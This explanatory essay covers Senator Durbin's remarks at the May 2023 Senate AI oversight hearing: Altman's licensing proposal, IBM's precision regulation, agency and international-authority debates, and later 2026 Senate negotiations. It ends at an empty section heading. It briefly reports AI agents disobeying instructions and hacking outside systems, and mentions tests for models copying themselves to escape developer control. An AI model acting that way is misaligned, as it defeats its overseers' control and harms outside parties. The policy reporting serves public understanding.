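# Dick Durbin's remarks at the May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman

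## What was the hearing, and how did Durbin open it?

On 16 May 2023 Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, spoke at a hearing on artificial intelligence where Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, testified. Durbin gave a short opening statement on whether AI differs in kind from earlier technology and whether a body like the Senate can keep pace with it. Later, when questioning the witnesses, he said he could not recall large corporations pleading with Congress to regulate them, asked which government agency could deal with AI, and said he did not want to repeat the government's mistake with online platforms.

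### The setting

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The Government Publishing Office printed the official text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

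Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software had generated the audio from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He said he was troubled that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.

Three witnesses testified under oath. Altman was a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chaired the company's AI ethics board. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies, was the critic on the panel. He had joined a public call for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*).

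ChatGPT was about six months old at the time of the hearing. Altman had dined the evening before with more than 60 House members and shown them what the chatbot could do, according to CNN (2023), and earlier that month he had gone to the White House with other technology executives. While he testified, another Senate committee held a hearing on the government's use of AI. The Spokesman-Review contrasted his warm reception from both parties with the contentious hearings Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok had faced. Fortune (2025) later described the testimony as the event that made Altman a global figure.

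Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) reports that only 16% of 1,008 adults surveyed in late April had ever used generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, but 71% were concerned about what AI could do to jobs and society. In a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 people, which ended the day before the hearing, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed, according to Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). But more people in the April survey put the responsibility for limiting AI's risks on the companies (53%) than on the government (44%), even though three in four had little or no trust in the companies to develop AI with the public's well-being in mind.

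### Section 230, licensing and precision regulation

Much of the hearing turned on one existing law and two proposals.

The law is Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a social network post, for example, can generally sue the person who wrote it but not the network. Blumenthal cited the provision in his opening as an example of a past mistake. Its relevance to AI was uncertain because a chatbot composes its own answers rather than merely hosting what other people write.

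Altman suggested a "combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above some threshold of capability. A developer would need a government permit to build or release such a model, and the government could revoke the permit. Later in the hearing, he added that a new agency should issue the licences.

Montgomery asked for what IBM calls precision regulation, which would regulate particular high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, a clear definition of which uses count as high-risk, a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and impact assessments for the higher-risk cases. The heavier duties would begin when somebody put a model to a sensitive use such as hiring, whereas licensing would require the maker of a very capable general model to get permission before any customer used it.

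### Durbin's place in the room

Durbin was not a member of the subcommittee. The official record lists him under "Also present", with Senators Booker, Welch and Graham. The committee's rules let any member of the full committee sit with any subcommittee during its hearings, but only the subcommittee's own members may vote. Durbin had put those rules into the Congressional Record (2023) in February.

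Durbin was still an unusually senior guest. Under the rules, the chair of the full committee largely decides which matters to refer to subcommittees, and an AI bill from Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee would still have had to get through the full committee, which Durbin led. He was also the Senate majority whip, responsible for rounding up his party's votes. He has since lost the chair along with his party's majority, and by August 2026 Senator Dick Durbin's office (2026) was describing him as Democratic whip and the committee's ranking member.

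### The opening statement

Durbin spoke third, after Blumenthal and Hawley. Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, could also have spoken but declined, saying he wanted to hear the witnesses.

Durbin started with children and social media. He said that the week before, the full committee had passed four bills against the abuse of children online "with unanimous roll calls". He said he could not remember another time when it had done that on so important an issue.

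Durbin's description of the votes was slightly inaccurate, because only one of the four bills received a unanimous roll call on final approval. On 11 May the committee approved his own bill, the STOP CSAM Act, by a roll call of 21 to 0, but it approved the SHIELD Act and the Project Safe Childhood Act by voice vote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2023) for that day. It had approved the fourth bill, the EARN IT Act, by voice vote a week earlier, according to the committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2023) for 4 May. His broader point about agreement is better supported. Neither results sheet records a senator voting against any of the four bills, although senators could go on record against something in a voice vote, as Ted Cruz did on 4 May over a nominee for US marshal. The day after the AI hearing, Durbin gave the timing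 correctly, telling the Senate that the committee had acted "over the last two weeks", according to his office's *Durbin Calls on Senate Colleagues to Support Efforts to Protect Children's Safety* (2023).

Durbin used the story to introduce AI, offering it as a sign that the committee mattered and could act together. But he also said that the issue in the story had been waiting for attention for almost two decades, which suggests that Congress is slow to address new technology.

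Durbin then turned to the sitcom "Seinfeld," which first appeared in 1989. He said that when he watches it, he marvels at how different the phones are from the ones people carry now. He asked whether that change in phones really represented a profound change in America, and answered, "Still unanswered."

Durbin's phone example is easy to confuse with a remark Blumenthal had made a few minutes earlier. Blumenthal predicted that people would one day look back at ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as they look back at the first clunky cell phones, because the technology was still young. Durbin was asking the harder question of whether a device can change almost beyond recognition while the society that uses it stays much the same. Later in the hearing, Marcus credited Durbin with the phone example but used it to make Blumenthal's point, arguing that people would laugh in 20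 years at how unreliable the AI of 2023 had been.

Durbin moved from the phones to what he called the basic question, whether AI is "a quantitative change in technology or a qualitative change". A quantitative change gives people more of what they already have, faster or cheaper, and existing laws can perhaps stretch to cover it, while a qualitative change brings something different in kind. Durbin explained why the distinction matters to a legislator when he asked whether AI was "so disruptive that we need to treat it differently than other forms of innovation". He reported that the experts he had heard from, whom he did not name, suggested the change was qualitative, but he did not quite adopt their view.

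If Durbin described the experts' view correctly, most of the public disagreed with it. When Ipsos asked Americans nearly the same question three weeks earlier, 55% expected AI to be one more technology among many, 36% thought it would fundamentally change American society, and 6% expected little impact.

Durbin's other "starting point", which he called humbling, was Congress's record of dealing with innovation and rapid change. He said, "We're not designed for that." The Senate in particular, he said, existed to do "just the opposite: slow things down, take a harder look at it", and to resist public sentiment until it was sure of doing the right thing.

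He then described AI's potential benefits, citing software that turns a website sketched on a napkin into working code and drug companies using AI to find new candidates for treating disease. He called the danger "profound, as well", but gave no example of it. Blumenthal had already listed several dangers, among them disinformation, housing discrimination, voice cloning and the loss of millions of jobs, so Durbin may have seen no need to repeat them. He ended by welcoming the bipartisan approach, predicting that government would have to "scramble to keep up with the pace of innovation", and calling the hearing "a great start".

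Durbin committed himself to little in his opening statement. His remark about scrambling to keep up with AI shows that he thought government had to respond to it, and he thought Congress was badly built for the job. He did not settle his own question about what kind of change AI represents, and he endorsed no bill, agency, licence or liability rule. He also did not mention Section 230, although he later told Altman that he had done so in his opening remarks. It was Blumenthal who had mentioned it. The provision is also absent from Durbin's opening in the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published on the day of the hearing, so its absence is not a gap in the printed record. The two texts of the opening differ only in small words and punctuation.

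### Did he tell Congress to go slowly?

Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation* presents Durbin's remarks about the Senate as firm advice, saying he "urged that Congress take things slowly" and warned his colleagues against tripping over their own feet while setting up guardrails.

Under that summary, Courthouse News slightly misquotes Durbin as saying that the Senate "was not created for that purpose, but to slow things down". The official record and Hendrix's transcript both include the words "just the opposite" between the two halves. With those words, Durbin is saying that the founders built the Senate to do the reverse of what the times call for. Omitting them makes the sentence read more like a statement of the chamber's mission, which a senator might be expected to agree with.

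Durbin's line was more likely an observation about Congress and its record than the recommendation the reporter took it for. He introduced the whole passage as humbling, which is an odd way to introduce a recommendation, and he ended by forecasting a scramble. The law firm Akin Gump, summarising the week's hearings for its clients, also recorded the line as an observation. The reporter's reading has some basis, because senators usually praise the Senate for taking a harder look and making sure it does the right thing, and Durbin never said that the design was wrong. Without his introduction and the forecast, it would be hard to choose between the two readings.

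Durbin's remarks on other occasions also suggest that he wanted Congress to act faster. In March 2023, at a hearing on competition in digital markets, he complained that the government's response to technology was "painfully slow, often understaffed, under informed", according to his office's *Durbin Questions Witnesses At Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Restoring Competition* (2023). At a later hearing on AI and human rights, he objected that "we stand by the sidelines" while people come to harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witness During Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He also told SAN, in *Senate chairman says Congress 'hardly up to the challenge' of regulating AI*, that the committees responsible for AI lacked the knowledge for the task. By contrast, Gary Peters, who chaired the other AI hearing on the day Altman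 testified, told reporters afterwards that lawmakers must "be thoughtful, deliberative" and not rush, according to Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

Durbin seems to have been admitting a weakness. He was not calling for the Senate to move faster, since he set no deadline and suggested no way to speed it up.

### What he went on to ask

Durbin questioned the witnesses after Blumenthal and Hawley, in seven-minute rounds. He called the day historic because he could not recall companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". He asked Altman what lessons from Section 230 might apply to AI, and he asked Montgomery why a company as large as IBM now wanted rules when the old inclination had been to leave a new industry alone.

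Durbin then repeated a doubt from his opening statement. He told the witnesses that they had described an enormous challenge, and that he was not sure government could respond "quickly and with enough expertise to deal with it". He asked Marcus which existing agency could take the job on. Durbin added that even a great American agency would have no power over what arrived from abroad, so he also asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said this was probably above his pay grade. Altman asked to add a word, and Durbin told him to be brief.

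## Were the companies really asking to be regulated?

Both companies asked Congress for rules, but different ones, and much of the burden would have fallen later or on someone else. OpenAI wanted permits for models more powerful than those it had released. IBM wanted rules on risky uses of AI, enforced mainly by existing agencies. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that a requirement much like the one he had proposed would be "disastrous".

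### The remark and its reception

Durbin said, "I can't recall when we've had people representing large corporations or private sector entities ..." He said many people in the Senate "have based their careers on the opposite", believing that the economy thrives if government "gets the hell out of the way". Instead, he was hearing a "stop me before I innovate again" message, a play on the murderer's line "stop me before I kill again". He added that he was curious "how we're going to achieve this", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record.

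HealthExec, a trade publication for hospital managers, used a shortened version of Durbin's remark in the title of *Heard on Capitol Hill*. Axios ran two stories, *OpenAI CEO in "historic" move calls for regulation before Congress* (2023) and *AI leaders*. The second described an industry "practically begging" for rules in "what might be the first time ever". GZERO Media's *Altman to Congress* more cautiously called such a request rare. Durbin had said only that he could not recall another case.

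Durbin's "plead" was a strong word for what the witnesses had said. Altman told the senators that regulation would be "critical" but suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he was firmer and called regulation "essential". Both companies were also there because Blumenthal had invited them.

Durbin's joke was less accurate, because neither company wanted to be stopped from innovating. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in development, Altman said that safety tests and audits mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause", and added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical, and had said in her opening statement that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation".

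### What Altman asked for

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed an agency to license models above a capability threshold. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted outside experts to audit whether models met those standards.

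Such a scheme depends heavily on its threshold, because a developer below it needs no licence. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define it. Altman said the easiest way was to measure the computing power that goes into a model, with a cut-off that could change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. His examples were influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

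Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time. He wanted it as models approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. That is hard to reconcile with his first example of a threshold to Ossoff, which was the ability to persuade. Earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, so that threshold might have caught GPT-4. But Altman had warned Ossoff that he was answering off the cuff. A month later he repeated in writing what he had told Hirono, so that remark is the better guide to his position.

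### What Montgomery asked for

Durbin found IBM's request the most surprising. He asked Montgomery to explain "the difference in thinking from the past and now" when a company of IBM's size came to the committee and said "please regulate us".

Montgomery replied that IBM had been calling for precision regulation for years and that "this is not a new position". She gave trust as the reason, calling it "our license to operate", by which she meant public acceptance rather than a government permit. IBM sells technology to other businesses, so it has a commercial reason to want those businesses' customers to accept AI.

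She was much less keen on a new regulator than Altman was. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." Asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes". She later told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that she did not want to slow down action on present risks. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency, she said "absolutely". But when he invited her to endorse looking for one, she talked about giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

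Her answer to Kennedy was less concrete than Altman's. Besides the elements of precision regulation, she wanted companies to disclose what data they had trained a model on and how the model performed. As an example of rules on use, she cited the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses.

Hirono raised a serious objection to this approach. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on use could separate the two. She ended her turn without waiting for a reply. Precision regulation works best when a product is built for one purpose, such as screening job applicants. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose maker does not know in advance what each user will ask for.

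### The written answers

After the hearing, Durbin sent both companies the same written question: which specific guardrails or regulations did they support?

IBM replied first, on 5 June. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) repeated the main elements of precision regulation and added two requests that were not in her opening statement. She asked for federal preemption, under which a federal law would override state laws on similar concerns. She also asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action", which would let people who had been harmed sue for themselves.

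The second request seems inconsistent with what she had said at the hearing. When Blumenthal told her that the duty of care she favoured fitted the idea of a private right of action, she answered, "Yes, that's exactly right," though she may have been agreeing only about the duty of care. IBM made both additions in the same list as its request for federal rules, and they would have limited who could regulate AI companies or take them to court.

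Montgomery also wrote that rules should target the businesses that deploy AI systems to the public, and noted that IBM did little business directly with consumers. Under that principle, many of the duties would have fallen on IBM's customers and on companies such as OpenAI.

In OpenAI's reply of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) gave Durbin the same text he gave Kennedy, who had asked a broader question about AI legislation. He began with existing laws that applied to AI and voluntary commitments companies could make. He then backed "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". Companies with a licence might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt the best available security. He noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing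 and banking.

Altman still supported licensing in his answer to Durbin but, as with Hirono, only for future models. He did not mention a new agency or independent audits, two of the three reforms he had proposed to Kennedy in person. He also left open how to define the models and how to avoid an undue burden on smaller firms. These omissions leave gaps in an answer about "specific" guardrails, but they do not amount to a retraction.

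### Had no industry asked before?

Companies had asked Congress for rules before. Later in the hearing, Coons told Montgomery that Congress had failed to deliver on data privacy "even though industry has been asking us" to regulate it, and she agreed.

In April 2018, Durbin questioned Mark Zuckerberg at a joint hearing of the Judiciary and Commerce Committees. Graham asked Zuckerberg at that hearing whether Facebook welcomed regulation, and Zuckerberg said yes, if it was the right regulation. A year later, Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in a Washington Post article. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went further in February 2022, when he asked the Senate Agriculture Committee, which included Durbin, to put more of his industry under federal supervision. FTX collapsed nine months later and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so a request for regulation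 is poor evidence that a company is safe.

Axios gave a better reason for calling the AI companies' request unusual. It noted that technology companies had usually asked for rules after their products caused a public outcry, whereas some AI companies were asking early in the technology's adoption. That is true of OpenAI, whose chatbot was still new, but it fits IBM less well, since Montgomery said the company had held its position for years.

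Durbin's point was stronger as a claim about how companies usually respond to regulation. Booker, too, said that most industries resist even reasonable regulation, and gave seatbelt laws as an example. The request for regulation was uncommon and came early, but it was not the first of its kind.

### Did the companies stand to gain?

Some people in the industry suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect their lead. Axios reported fears that regulation at that point could lock in the leaders of the AI race, including Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft. A licence can have this effect because a company must spend money and time on it before selling anything. OpenAI could afford the lawyers and safety tests, but a start-up might not be able to. Marcus warned the senators about the same danger, and Altman acknowledged it.

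But Altman had asked for rules that would affect his own company most. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and should not slow down small start-ups or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. When Graham suggested that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, Altman agreed. He also told the committee that his worst fear was that the industry would do "significant harm to the world", which people selling a product don't usually volunteer.

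Marcus vouched for the sincerity of Altman's fears, even though he had told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". Blumenthal thought the willingness to take part was "genuine and authentic".

Altman could have been sincere and still have favoured rules that suited OpenAI. The company's response to actual legislation is better evidence than his manner at the hearing. Blumenthal had described a pattern in which industries say they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule.

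### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI had already faced a concrete proposal for regulation in Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records of the company's dealings with European officials, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. That September, the company sent a seven-page paper in which it argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, should not automatically count as "high risk", a label that carried requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

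The company also made narrower requests. It opposed an amendment that would have put a system in the high-risk class if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, and argued that the Act's labelling rules were enough. It wanted exceptions for some uses in work and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. It also asked to be allowed to make safety updates to a system without a long official assessment first, a change that could have made its products safer.

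OpenAI got much of this. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general models a shorter list of duties, Perrigo reported. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said the paper showed OpenAI using the public benefits of AI to mask a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but objected to proposals to make those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its comments, that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and that it had supported the separate category for large general models.

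OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the hearing, so it had not broken a promise to Durbin. The paper also doesn't plainly contradict Altman's licensing proposal, because GPT-3 would presumably have been below his threshold. But it does show that OpenAI, when faced with a detailed draft, wanted regulation to focus on how people used its systems. That was close to IBM's position in Washington and quite different from licensing the model itself. In May 2023 Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later said it had no plans to leave.

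### California and the return to the Senate

The next test of the companies' support for regulation was SB 1047, a California bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have placed safety requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It set its threshold partly by computing power, the method Altman had told Ossoff would be easiest. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, while restating its support for federal regulation. OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress* quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, arguing for national policy over a "patchwork of state laws". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reports that the letter also raised concerns about American competitiveness.

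Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

OpenAI's position was consistent on its face with Altman's testimony, because he had asked for a federal agency, not 50 state ones. But Congress had not created that agency or passed any comparable law, so in practice opposing the state bill meant opposing the only one of the two proposals that was close to taking effect. Wiener's reply suggests that the company objected more to who made the rule than to what it required.

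That defence does not apply to what Altman said about federal rules when he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. The 2023 hearing had been about oversight, but this one, before the Commerce Committee, was titled "Winning the AI Race" (Altman 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). Hendrix reports that Altman told the senators it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, and that he repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation.

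The forecaster Peter Wildeford described the rejected proposal slightly differently, as requiring government approval before a model's release. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes him asking what had changed since Altman proposed a licensing agency. The post's guess is that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a different mood in Washington. In 2023, Altman had asked for tests that a model had to pass before release and a licence that the government could refuse, so on either description he was now opposing a central part of his own request.

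In 2025 Altman stressed that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down", as Fortune reported from a hearing about competition with China. He had raised the same worry at the 2023 hearing, but he still wanted a new AI agency then. When Welch asked what could go wrong with one, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry enough for China "or somebody else" to make faster progress.

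## Which agency did Durbin think could handle AI?

Durbin did not name an agency. He asked Gary Marcus which one could do the job, said he hoped Congress would create "a great U.S. agency", and then objected that it would have no power over AI from abroad. By December 2026 Congress had not created an AI regulator, and no international body had the power to regulate AI.

### The exchange

Durbin introduced his doubts about Congress by saying its members were "a pretty smart lot of people" but maybe not as smart as they thought. He then put his question to Marcus.

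Marcus said many agencies could respond "in some ways" and named the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. A phone scam that uses a cloned voice, for example, might concern both agencies, but neither is responsible for checking voice-cloning software before its release.

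Marcus therefore wanted a "Cabinet-level organization", whose head would rank with the secretaries who run the main departments. He argued that AI posed too many risks, and changed too quickly, for agencies to follow it alongside their other work. He said the job also needed technical expertise and somebody to coordinate the agencies. He conceded that this would not fully solve Durbin's problem of a fast-changing world. Congress would first have to pass a law creating the agency, and Durbin had just doubted that Congress could act quickly. Once the agency existed, though, it could update its rules without a new law each time.

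A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) wrote that the new agency would coordinate existing ones and look for gaps in the law. He also wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review for medicines. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), and outside experts could demand more data. A small release for research might need only registration. The level of scrutiny would thus depend on how many people a system would reach, whereas Altman wanted licensing to depend on what a model could do.

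Durbin came closest to endorsing a proposal at the hearing when he said he hoped for a great agency. But he worried about what would "bombard us from outside the United States", so he asked about a fair international authority.

Marcus, who had already called for an international agency in an essay for The Economist, told Durbin that companies might support the idea. He said that models are expensive to train and that companies would not want to train a separate one for each of 190 countries. He added that American states might differ too, and that the extra training would use a lot of energy.

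This explains why a company might want uniform rules, but not why China would accept them or what would make them fair. Marcus also probably exaggerated the cost, since a company can often adapt one model to local rules with filters or some additional training, which is much cheaper than starting again.

Altman said the United States should "do things first" but that the world needed something global. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent and acknowledged that the idea sounded naive. He thought it could work because training an advanced model takes specialised chips that few suppliers can provide, and because the United States has power over the companies involved and could set standards that other countries would need to follow.

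Altman told Graham soon afterwards that this did not have to be a world organisation, as long as the controls had "global effect". He described American rules backed by American control of chips, which other countries might not consider fair. Durbin's turn ended before he could pursue the question.

### Is nuclear technology a good comparison?

Durbin called CERN "the international arbiter of nuclear research", though he said he was unsure whether that was fair. The description was inaccurate, because CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva with no power to license or inspect anyone else's work. Its member countries share the cost of large particle accelerators. Marcus had mentioned CERN in his opening statement as a model for international research on AI safety. Durbin asked him what CERN was but went straight on to his question about agencies, and Marcus answered that instead.

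The IAEA is closer to what Durbin was asking about. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. But they work under agreements with governments and cannot force their way in. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Blumenthal told the witnesses that government regulation had five failures for every success, and he included the IAEA in that criticism.

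Durbin's better reason for setting the nuclear examples aside was that government "was involved in that from day one, at least in the United States". The US government built the first atomic bombs, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. When the government began to license those companies, it already employed many of the experts and controlled the nuclear material. By contrast, private companies developed the leading AI models and employ many of the people who understand them, so a new regulator would have to catch up with the industry.

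Durbin also said that AI "doesn't necessarily have a boundary". Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storage room, but anyone who obtains a trained model can send a copy abroad over the internet. Altman's point about chips is the best reply, because chips are physical goods that governments can track and stop. Restricting chips gives a government some control over who can train a powerful model, but much less over who can use one that somebody has already published.

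Durbin went too far in suggesting that an American agency would have no influence over foreign AI. The FDA regulates imported medicines, and the European AI Act covers American companies that sell in Europe. An American regulator could likewise set conditions for foreign companies that want American customers. It would have far less influence over a foreign government or a criminal group that sells nothing in the United States, and Durbin's word "bombard" suggests that he was thinking of such threats.

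### The case for an agency, and the objections

Graham and Welch shared Durbin's doubts about Congress but were more certain that an agency was the answer. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Welch said he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology. He pointed out that Congress had set up commissions when railroads were overrunning farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules. He trusted an American agency more than international discussions, although Altman thought the country could pursue both.

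Coons challenged Montgomery's preference for existing regulators, saying they were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed. Her approach would therefore have needed help from Congress too, though perhaps less.

Blumenthal was more worried about whether any agency could do the job. He warned that Congress could create ten agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Durbin had doubted that Congress had enough expertise, but if Blumenthal was right, handing the problem to an agency would not by itself solve it. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said, to laughter, that he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend other people. A regulator that relies on the industry to suggest its staff may struggle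 to stay independent.

Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus, who supported an agency, also warned of regulatory capture, in which the government would appear to act but little would change.

Hawley mainly worried that the regulator would be too friendly to the companies, while Marcus also worried about the burden on small competitors. Marcus wanted independent scientists involved in evaluating AI systems, and their outside advice could help keep the regulator from favoring the industry. Lighter rules for small developers could reduce their burden. Since companies can also lobby Congress and influence existing agencies, the risk of regulatory capture is a weaker reason to reject a new agency than to design it carefully.

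### What did Congress do?

Welch told the hearing that he and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, would reintroduce their bill for a federal commission on digital platforms. They did so two days later, but the bill did not become law.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation under which companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body for advanced general-purpose models and some high-risk uses. Hawley had evidently become more willing to consider an agency. The framework included conflict-of-interest rules to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, and it kept his idea of lawsuits. Two years later they introduced a bill to make developers of advanced models go through an Energy Department testing programme before release, but Congress passed neither plan.

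The Senate returned to the subject in September 2026, after reports that AI agents had disobeyed instructions and hacked outside systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

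This plan combined parts of what the witnesses had wanted in 2023. It relied on an existing department, as Montgomery preferred, and the Commerce Department already had AI safety researchers. It also let the government stop a model before release, as Altman had proposed. That power may be weaker than licensing, because a company might be free to release a model unless the government acts. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

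*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that they also disagreed about how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or help create biological or nuclear weapons. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the committee, said he aimed to address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

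The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations that opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. They also demanded that companies not write the rules themselves, a position close to Marcus's and Hawley's warnings about capture.

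*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, because the two parties had not agreed on one.

Democrats were also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between those ready to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued from the left for using existing laws, a position close to Montgomery's in 2023. In October Cantwell published her own framework, which gave the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

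Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many AI bills after they take control in January 2027, and that the Republican-led Congress had declined to restrict the technology. The plans include independent testing of advanced systems and clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm, but EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) mentions no new agency. President Trump has repeatedly rejected binding rules for AI, according to InternetUA's *Демократи планують внести безліч законопроєктів щодо ШІ, коли отримають контроль над Конгресом* (2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that in early December Democrats were still arguing that the speed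 of AI development demanded action.

Durbin seems to have had little part in these efforts. Rozen lists Cruz, Cantwell, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar as involved in the September discussions, but not Durbin, who does not sit on the Commerce Committee. He does not appear to have endorsed the commission bill or the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. His own AI bill, the AI LEAD Act, relies on the courts. He chose not to run for re-election in 2026, so he will leave the Senate when his party takes control of it.

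### Is there an international authority?

No international body can license AI models or inspect the companies that build them. At the hearing, Coons suggested something more modest, a body like the UN climate panel, which gives governments a shared scientific account of climate change even when they disagree about what to do. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a similar scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but has no power to regulate.

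The American control of chips that Altman described has also proved incomplete. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers had taken the company's advanced AI chips to China, according to the Associated Press.

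## What lesson did Durbin draw from social media?

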